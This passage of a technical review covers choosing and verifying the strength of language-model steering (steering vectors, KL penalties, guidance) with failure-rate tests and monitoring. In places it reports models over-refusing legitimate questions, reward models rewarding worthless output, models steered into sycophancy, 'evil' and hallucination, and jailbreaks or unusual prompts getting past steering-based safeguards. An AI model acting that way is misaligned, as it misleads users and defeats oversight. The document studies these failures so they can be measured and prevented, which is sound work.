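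| KL coefficient (stronger as β falls) | Fast gains in reward | Reward approaches its maximum | Clear with a flawed reward, not guaranteed with a correct one | Only top-scoring outputs remain |
| Emphasis in words | Naming the property does most of the work | Changes in steps or not at all | Forceful wording can overshoot | No defined extreme |
| System-prompt amplification (κ) | Better instruction-following, sometimes with immediate losses | Still rising on some tests, falling on others | Near κ = 1 for instructions | Not tested |

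When the strength of a tilt is small, the gain grows in proportion to the strength and the KL divergence grows with its square, so the first gains should come with little divergence. Guidance and training with a KL penalty both tend to start this way. Steering vectors fit this pattern least well. On Gemma 2 2B, a vector at the middle layer lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points without reducing toxicity. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries towards toxicity, quality dropped before any toxic text appeared.

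The S-curve explains the second failure. If a model almost never writes toxic text, a small push has little visible effect because it multiplies a probability close to zero. A push large enough to have a visible effect also lowers quality by more than a small amount. The Gemma result has a different explanation, probably a wrong vector or layer, since Gemma was already producing toxic text that steering could have reduced.

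A tilt can't raise the average score above that of the best possible output, so control should eventually level off. The best evidence that different methods share this pattern comes from Xu and colleagues, who saw it when they scaled up steering vectors, direct weight changes and LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to a model's weights. But all three methods add a change to the output of a layer, so we can't infer much from this about guidance or wording. The result also may not apply to β, because multiplying a finished weight change is different from retraining with a smaller β.

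Saturation describes system-prompt amplification less well than it describes the other settings. Between κ = 1 and κ = 2, Llama's refusals of questions outside its role rose and its instruction-following fell, and neither curve levelled off. Refusals can't exceed 100 per cent, so the refusal curve must flatten beyond the tested range. The fall in instruction-following is harder to explain by saturation. Amplification favours words that the system prompt makes more likely, and these aren't always the words that best carry out the instruction.

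Usefulness peaks when each further increase in strength adds less control and does more damage, but where it peaks depends on how control and quality are weighted. Suppose each step adds 10 points of control and lowers quality by 2, then 5, then 12 points. With equal weights, usefulness peaks after the second step. If control counts double, the third step still increases it. Maiorca and colleagues found that the best λ was 1 using an equally weighted average of similarity to the style and similarity to the prompt, so other weights could change the best value.

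The KL coefficient fits this pattern worst when the reward is correct. Lowering β makes the gold reward rise and then fall if the reward model is flawed, but with a reliable check on the answer, it never reduces the ideal model's success rate, and some developers have set β to zero. A peak can still appear in abilities that the reward doesn't cover, or in the variety of solutions.

Only steering vectors clearly make the output stop depending on the input, because the same vector goes into the model whatever the prompt. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that this can begin at ordinary strengths. They steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals, then prompted it with "Once upon a time", which the unsteered model continued with a tale about an old man and his two sons. At λ = 1, two of three steering methods led the model to continue with computer code instead. With the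 classifier that limits steering to relevant tokens, all three methods produced a story about an old man, even at λ = 2.

Guidance is the method least likely to lose the prompt, because it strengthens the prompt's influence. At every step, it recalculates its push from the difference that the prompt makes to the model's prediction. The starting noise loses influence instead, so pictures for one prompt resemble each other while pictures for different prompts stay different. Training with a very small β has a similar effect in the ideal case, since the model settles on the highest-scoring outputs for each prompt. Loss of variety is therefore much more common across the settings than loss of the prompt.

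### Moving too far or towards the wrong target

Some losses come from moving the model away from its normal behaviour. Steering can push an activation to values that the later layers can't process properly, and guidance can push a picture's colours out of their normal range. Even a perfect tilt towards the right target loses variety as it moves away from the reference distribution.

Other losses come from a target that includes something unwanted. A reward model may give its highest score to a worthless response, and a gratitude vector may also encode the topic of the texts used to build it. Lowering the strength limits this damage but also reduces control, so the remedy is a better reward, vector or comparison prompt.

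Changing the target while keeping control fixed can separate the loss caused by the target from the loss caused by control. Dong and colleagues in effect did this when they replaced the default comparison prompt with a description of an overly helpful assistant. Llama then accepted far more legitimate questions at nearly the same refusal rate. Much of the original loss therefore came from the comparison prompt rather than the amount of refusal.

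Another way is to keep the distance fixed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors with control vectors of the same length, with vectors built from examples whose labels are shuffled, and with vectors that cause the same KL divergence on unrelated text. The study uses these controls to check whether a change in behaviour comes from the intended direction, but they could also help explain losses in quality. If a shuffled vector of equal length does as much damage as the real one, distance is probably responsible, while any extra damage from the real vector probably comes from its direction.

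In reinforcement learning, the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that quality degrades because the reward model is an imperfect target. Better reward models raised the gold reward, while a KL penalty made no measurable difference to it at a given KL distance from the initial model.

Sometimes the steering direction is right for only some inputs. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered an image generator to blur pictures of bananas and five other subjects. An ordinary steering vector blurred unrelated pictures just as much, and lowering λ reduced the blurring equally in both groups. With the classifier added, most of the blurring was in the intended pictures. Adding the classifier also reduced toxic text in Qwen 2.5 7B. With perplexity allowed to rise by at most 5 per cent and MMLU accuracy to fall by at most 3 per cent, 14.2 per cent of completions were toxic with the ordinary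 vector and 9.8 per cent with the classifier added.

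## Choosing an operating range and checking it

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared steering methods under fixed limits on perplexity and MMLU accuracy. A developer can choose a strength in the same way, by setting limits on the losses and then looking for the most control within them. The strengths that meet every limit make up the operating range. Finding it and keeping it valid takes seven steps:

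1. State the least control that would be useful and the largest acceptable loss of each kind.
2. Sweep the strength upwards from its neutral value on a set of calibration inputs.
3. Discard the strengths at which the output degenerates.
4. Choose a strength from the rest.
5. Test that strength on new inputs.
6. Monitor the model in use.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 5 after any change to the model, the vector or the prompt.

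For steps 3 and 4, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a two-step rule based on their theory of steering vectors. The developer first finds the largest coefficient at which the output has not clearly degenerated and rules out everything above it. The developer then searches the remaining range for the coefficient that makes the concept most common while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit.

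### Limits and signs of collapse

Each kind of quality loss that matters needs its own limit. Herbster and colleagues set a limit only for coherence when they chose their settings, so two of the three settings for honesty on Llama passed despite large losses on MMLU. A limit on MMLU loss would have ruled both out. Limits are best set before the sweep, because it is tempting to relax one after seeing how much it reduces control.

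Taimeskhanov and colleagues name two signs of degeneration. The first is that nearly all the probability falls on a few tokens, which a developer can detect from a low average entropy of the next-token distribution. Ordinary text also contains many predictable tokens, so the entropy should be compared with that of the unsteered model. The second is that the output no longer depends on the prompt, so unrelated prompts get similar answers. Another warning sign is a hyphen or full stop as the most likely next token. A judge that only looks for the concept can miss all of these, since it would still find joy in a page that just repeats the word "happiness".

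The sweep's steps must be small enough to show where collapse begins. The OLMo model that Pinto steered collapsed between coefficients of 30 and 43, so doubling the coefficient at each step could have missed the useful range.

When the steering coefficient α is small, cross-entropy on ordinary text rises with the square of α, so one measurement gives a rough first estimate of the largest α a budget allows. If cross-entropy rises by 0.02 nats at α = 1, a budget of 0.08 nats allows α of about 2. The estimate is only good near zero, so the sweep still has to confirm it. When strength means how heavily outputs are selected by a reward model's scores, HedgeTune can estimate the best value.

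### Requesting a particular intensity

Some uses need a specific amount of a trait rather than the largest acceptable amount. A study of flattery, for example, might need answers that show several degrees of it. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin and colleagues measure how a trait's score changes with flow time, then use that curve to find the flow time for a target score. For each trait, they use ten questions for calibration and ten others for testing. The model answers every calibration question ten times at each of 13 flow times, from 0 to 3, and a judge scores the trait from 0 to 100.

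Jin and colleagues then use isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never falls. Where one average score is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their mean. Averages of 10, 35, 31 and 60 at flow times of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 become 10, 33, 33 and 60. They join the points with straight lines and invert the curve to find the flow time for a requested score. A score of 50 requires a flow time of 1.81, and a score of 33 requires 1, the lowest flow time that reaches it. They mark requests outside the fitted range as unreachable before testing begins.

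This method can select a badly wrong strength if the sweep includes strengths at which the trait has already collapsed. For example, fitting the curve turns averages of 10, 60 and 20 into 10, 40 and 40, so a request for 40 would select a strength that gives 60. The developer should therefore discard the collapsed range before fitting the curve.

On new questions, the Qwen model came fairly close to the requested levels of sycophancy:

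| Requested average | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow time | 0.40 | 1.11 | 1.49 | 2.20 |
| Measured average | 12.9 | 37.1 | 56.3 | 80.5 |

Jin and colleagues requested these four levels for seven traits, which makes 28 targets per model. In a separate test on three of the traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), they chose the setting with the most expression that kept average coherence at 75 or more on the calibration questions. They then checked whether coherence stayed above that floor on the new ones:

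| Model | Reachable targets (of 28) | Average error (points) | Reachable and coherent on new questions | Traits that kept the coherence floor at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 6.1 | 19 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 6.2 | 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 4.7 | 13 | 3 of 3 |

Gemma has the smallest error, but that figure covers only half the targets. Optimism had one reachable target on each model, probably because the unsteered models were already fairly optimistic and the flow time couldn't go below zero. Some individual errors were large. Requesting a hallucination score of 80 gave 61 on Qwen, and requesting 20 gave 38 on Llama. The Llama error came at a flow time of only 0.12, so the almost unsteered model probably made up more on the test questions than on the calibration questions.

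Coherence fell below the floor more often at the strongest settings because Jin and colleagues chose the most expressive setting that passed. Such a setting tends to be close to the floor, and sometimes it passed by luck. The intermediate requests were mostly further from the floor, and 52 of the 56 reachable ones stayed above 75. A developer who needs a coherence of 75 in use could therefore require about 80 in calibration, or calibrate with more than ten questions.

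Calibration also works with ordinary steering vectors. In a follow-up with 12 requests on Qwen, a vector built from the difference between two averages could reach nine of them, with an average error of 8.2 points. The learned controller, after further training, could reach 11, with an average error of 6.2 points. These errors are averaged over different sets of requests, so they don't show which method is more accurate.

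### What an average can hide

A controller that is calibrated on average can still miss the requested level in a single answer. When Jin and colleagues asked Qwen whether modern architecture lacks charm, its answers at the four requested levels of sycophancy, one per level, scored 0, 27, 78 and 84. In Llama, an answer requested at 40 scored 83. Both examples come from controllers with further training, and Jin and colleagues picked them for readability, so they don't show how common such deviations are.

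Averages are even less informative about rare failures. If normal answers score 91 for coherence and one in a hundred is gibberish that scores 0, the average is still 90. If normal answers score 90, one in six can score 0 and the average will still meet a floor of 75. A developer who cares about rare failures has to define what counts as a failure, such as a coherence score below 50, and limit how often it happens.

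### How many trials a limit needs

Suppose a developer requires that fewer than 1 per cent of responses fail. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. So 299 trials without a failure support a rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials to 473. For a limit of one in 10,000, the same confidence requires about 30,000 trials without a failure.

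Testing several strengths and keeping any that passes weakens this conclusion. If ten strengths each had a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one completed 299 trials without a failure. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed 5 per cent chance of a false pass equally among the ten strengths, giving each 0.5 per cent. Each strength then needs 528 trials without a failure, or 5,280 in all.

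*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called fixed-sequence testing. The developer orders the strengths before seeing the calibration data, tests each at the full 5 per cent instead of dividing it among them, and stops at the first that fails. Every strength that passes before then counts as verified. For losses that grow with strength, the natural order is from weakest to strongest.

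No division of the error is necessary because one particular strength is the first in the order to exceed the limit. To accept any bad strength, the procedure must first accept that one, and the chance of this is at most 5 per cent. These are the numbers of clean trials for a limit of 1 per cent:

| Procedure | Trials per strength | Most trials for ten strengths |
|---|---|---|
| One strength chosen in advance | 299 | – |
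| Ten strengths, error divided equally | 528 | 5,280 |
| Ten strengths in a fixed order, stopping at the first that fails | 299 | 2,990 |

This guarantee holds even if the loss does not rise steadily. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that a steady rise only makes the result easier to interpret and the test more likely to accept good settings. If failures are common at weak strengths and rare at moderate ones, a search that starts at the weakest strength stops immediately and accepts nothing. Starting at several points avoids this, but the developer must then divide the allowed error among them.

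Weak steering usually gives too little control, so an upward search through strengths should not include a minimum level of control among its limits. The developer can first check which strengths keep the losses within their limits, then choose the one with the most control from those that pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the developer can use the same data for both steps without weakening the guarantee on the losses.

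A test that allows no failures can reject good settings. A strength with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent is well within the limit, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. When strengths are tested in a fixed sequence, one unlucky failure ends the search. With 1,000 trials, the test can allow four failures, and the same strength passes 44 per cent of the time.

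The number of trials needed also depends on the statistical test. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score between 0 and 1. With no failures and a limit of 1 per cent, it needs 14,979 trials. The combined Hoeffding–Bentkus test in *Learn then Test* also works for scores between 0 and 1 but needs only 299 trials in this case.

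All these figures assume independent trials. *Persona Dosing* tested each setting with 100 responses. If these were independent and none failed, they could support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. But they came from only ten questions. If some questions nearly always cause failures and others never do, repeated answers to the same question add almost no information, and ten questions without a failure support only a claim that the rate is below 26 per cent. More questions with fewer answers each would give a stronger test.

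*When to Forget* (2026), a study of AI agents that edit their own context during long tasks, avoids this mistake by testing at the level of whole tasks. It checks candidate rules in a fixed order against two kinds of risk, each with a limit of 20 per cent, and returns the last acceptable rule. If none passes, the agent leaves its context unchanged. The study divides the 5 per cent error allowance between the two risks, which is more cautious than necessary because a bad rule can be accepted only if it passes the test for a limit it exceeds.

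### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a related method that needs less data but offers a weaker guarantee. It gives every calibration input a loss between 0 and 1, which can be a simple pass or fail. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, sets out the rule. For a loss that grows with strength, it means choosing the greatest strength at which

(total loss on n calibration inputs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

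Adding 1 to the total loss counts the next, unseen input as a complete failure. With 199 inputs and a limit of 5 per cent, the total loss before this addition can be at most 9. A limit of 1 per cent can be met with as few as 99 inputs if none of them fails.

The guarantee limits the expected loss on a new input, averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so a particular set can still lead to a bad choice. A strength that fails 2 per cent of the time has a 14 per cent chance of producing no failures in 99 trials, compared with 0.2 per cent in 299 trials. Fixed-sequence testing is therefore better when a developer will calibrate once and then use the result widely.

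The standard method also requires that no input's loss falls as the strength rises. Steering often breaks this condition, because the same increase can improve one answer and spoil another. Angelopoulos notes that the guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly. The paper proves weaker guarantees that depend on how much the chosen strength changes when one calibration input is added or removed. With 1,000 inputs and eleven candidate strengths, its formula for arbitrary losses allows the expected loss to exceed the limit by about 6.7 percentage points, which is too much for a limit of 1 per cent. The formula also assumes that some setting has zero loss on every input, which may not be true even of an unsteered model.

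Searching over two settings at once requires a different method. *CARE* (2026), a safety check for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to limit invented content because that check depends on one threshold. Its check for omissions depends on two settings, so it uses fixed-sequence testing instead.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to how far a trained model may move from a safe one. It caps the ratio of the trained model's probability to the safe model's for each output. If the safe model gives an answer a probability of 1 per cent and the trained model gives it 30 per cent, a cap of 5 reduces the 30 per cent to 5 per cent before normalisation. The capped model matches the safe model when the cap is very low and the trained model when it is very high. The cap also limits the capped model's KL divergence from the safe model. The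 developer chooses the cap from measured risk, instead of choosing β or using a KL budget such as the one Aouad and colleagues derive from the amount of preference data.

To choose the cap, Prinster and colleagues estimate the risk under each candidate cap by reweighting outputs from earlier models, starting with the safe one. They search from the safest cap upwards and stop when the estimate, with an allowance for the next input, exceeds the limit. In a synthetic task resembling molecule design, more than 80 per cent of the uncapped model's proposals eventually broke the constraints. The cap controlled this rate, and with a limit above 60 per cent, the capped model found slightly better designs than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

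That tolerance would be far too high for most safety purposes. The guarantee also holds only on average, with an extra margin that depends on how stable the choice of cap is. It requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. None of these studies tests image guidance, but the same methods would apply if a judge marked each picture as acceptable or not.

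### Strengths that adapt to the input

The useful range of coefficients varies with the prompt, so a fixed coefficient is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. Adaptive steering varies the strength with the input, unlike guidance schedules, which vary it over time.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* describes a method that steers less when an activation already matches the wanted behaviour. The method also has a gate that reduces the strength for unusual prompts, since the strength could otherwise be large for a prompt unlike the calibration examples. If the gate starts to close at the 90th percentile of unusualness among those examples, a prompt at the 95th gets half the strength, and a prompt more unusual than all of them gets none.

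The gate is sensible for a vector that adds a tone of voice, because an unusual prompt gets the model's normal behaviour. It is riskier for a vector meant to prevent harm, since an attacker could look for unusual prompts that switch the vector off.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only when a response starts to look unsafe. A small network uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that the finished response will be safe. The method rejects any next token that would bring this estimate below a threshold c, and draws another. Tokens that pass keep their original relative probabilities, whereas a tilt would change all of them.

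If the estimates were perfect, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs would be at most

c / (1 − c) × average odds of an unsafe response

where the average is over the prompts that led to safe responses. If every prompt has a 90 per cent chance of a safe response and c is 0.3, the limit is 4.8 per cent. Real estimates contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by conformal risk control on safe responses they had held back. The method suits this problem, because raising the threshold can only add interventions to a given response. In their tests, the measured rate closely followed the requested one.

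This guarantee limits needless interventions but not harmful responses. In one comparison on three datasets, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84 to 93.5 per cent, from 76 to 93.5 per cent and from 86 to 92.5 per cent. But its settings allowed it to disturb up to 45, 85 and 65 per cent of safe responses. A method based on a tilt reached 90.5, 79.5 and 88.5 per cent harmless responses on the same datasets. The filter seems to give a better trade-off, since at comparable safety its responses stayed closer to the unsteered model's.

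An adaptive method still has settings to choose, such as the threshold or the point where the gate starts to close. A developer can sweep and verify these in the same way, treating the whole rule as one candidate. The rule must stay fixed during the test.

### Settings used together

Two settings can each meet the limits alone and exceed them together. For two small tilts with scores T₁ and T₂ and strengths s₁ and s₂, the quadratic law from earlier gives a total KL cost of about

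½ × variance of (s₁T₁ + s₂T₂)

Suppose each tilt alone shifts the output distribution by 0.1 nats. Together they shift it by 0.2 nats if their scores are uncorrelated, 0.4 nats if both raise the same outputs in the same proportions, and zero if their effects are exactly opposite. The scores for "formal" and "polite" are probably positively correlated, so a developer who adds both will probably need less of each.

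Larger strengths can interact in ways this formula doesn't capture, as they did when Braun and colleagues combined a prompt with a steering vector. A developer who edits the system prompt should therefore recheck the steering coefficient.

Testing every combination soon requires too many responses. Three settings with ten values each give 1,000 combinations. If the error is divided equally among them and the limit is 1 per cent, each combination needs 986 clean trials, or nearly a million responses in total. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest splitting the data, using one part to rank promising combinations and the other to test them in that order. If the first ten or so include a good one, a few thousand responses may be enough.

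### Monitoring and recalibration

Tests on single answers can miss problems that build up over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues measure repetition across turns by the share of sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn and the share of four-word sequences that have already appeared. Both normally rise as a conversation gets longer, so the warning sign is a faster rise than in unsteered conversations of the same length.

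Developers should monitor the inputs too, because the guarantee from Prinster and colleagues depends on inputs staying similar to those used in calibration. They recommend statistical tests that accumulate evidence of a shift as inputs arrive, so that developers know when to recalibrate. A shift in topic, language or typical length can make recalibration necessary even if the model hasn't changed.

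A change to the model, even an improvement, calls for a new sweep. When Jin and colleagues trained their Qwen controller further, the flow time needed to reach a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. They did not test the new controller at 1.49, but it scored 81 at 1.18, so at 1.49 it would probably have scored above 80 instead of 60.

The coherence limit also needs rechecking. After similar training on Llama, average expression of three traits rose from 57 to 75, while coherence fell from 79 to 74. The setting chosen for "evil" met the coherence minimum of 75 on the calibration questions but scored only 64 on new ones. Prompts need similar caution, since Anthropic warns that wording written for older models can affect newer ones too strongly.

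### Risks that a sweep can't exclude

A verified failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker will choose different ones. If one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a test of 299 random prompts has a 97 per cent chance of including no such phrasing. Someone who tries thousands of phrasings may well find one that works and then use it every time.

Goyal and Daumé show that ordinary checks can easily miss this. In Llama-3.1-8B, their vector, built from a difference between averages, barely changed safety on plain harmful requests but roughly halved it under jailbreaks. Of the twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, two had tested whether closely related behaviour stayed the same, and none had tested whether it held up under attack. A separate test with known jailbreaks would have exposed the problem in their models, but it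 can't show that a model would resist attacks nobody has tried.

A faulty judge makes the procedure unreliable. If the judge misses 70 per cent of failures, a test showing a measured failure rate below 1 per cent is evidence only that the true rate is below 3.3 per cent. Running more trials doesn't correct this, because the judge keeps making the same mistakes. Einbinder and colleagues used the same Llama model to label their training data and to evaluate the results, so the filter may have learned some of the judge's errors, and the evaluation would not reveal them.

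Using several judges can expose some of these errors. Jin and colleagues had three more models score answers from their controller and from an ordinary steering vector. All three gave the controller's answers higher coherence scores, by 12 to 16 points, but none of their scores showed a statistically significant difference in how closely the two methods hit their targets. Several judges can still miss the same errors, so people should check a sample of the answers, including some that every judge passed.

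Even an accurate judge measures only what its instructions describe. When Jin and colleagues steered Qwen towards hallucination and asked about a made-up processor, one answer described the processor's advances as fact but still scored 84 for coherence, because the text was fluent and well organised.
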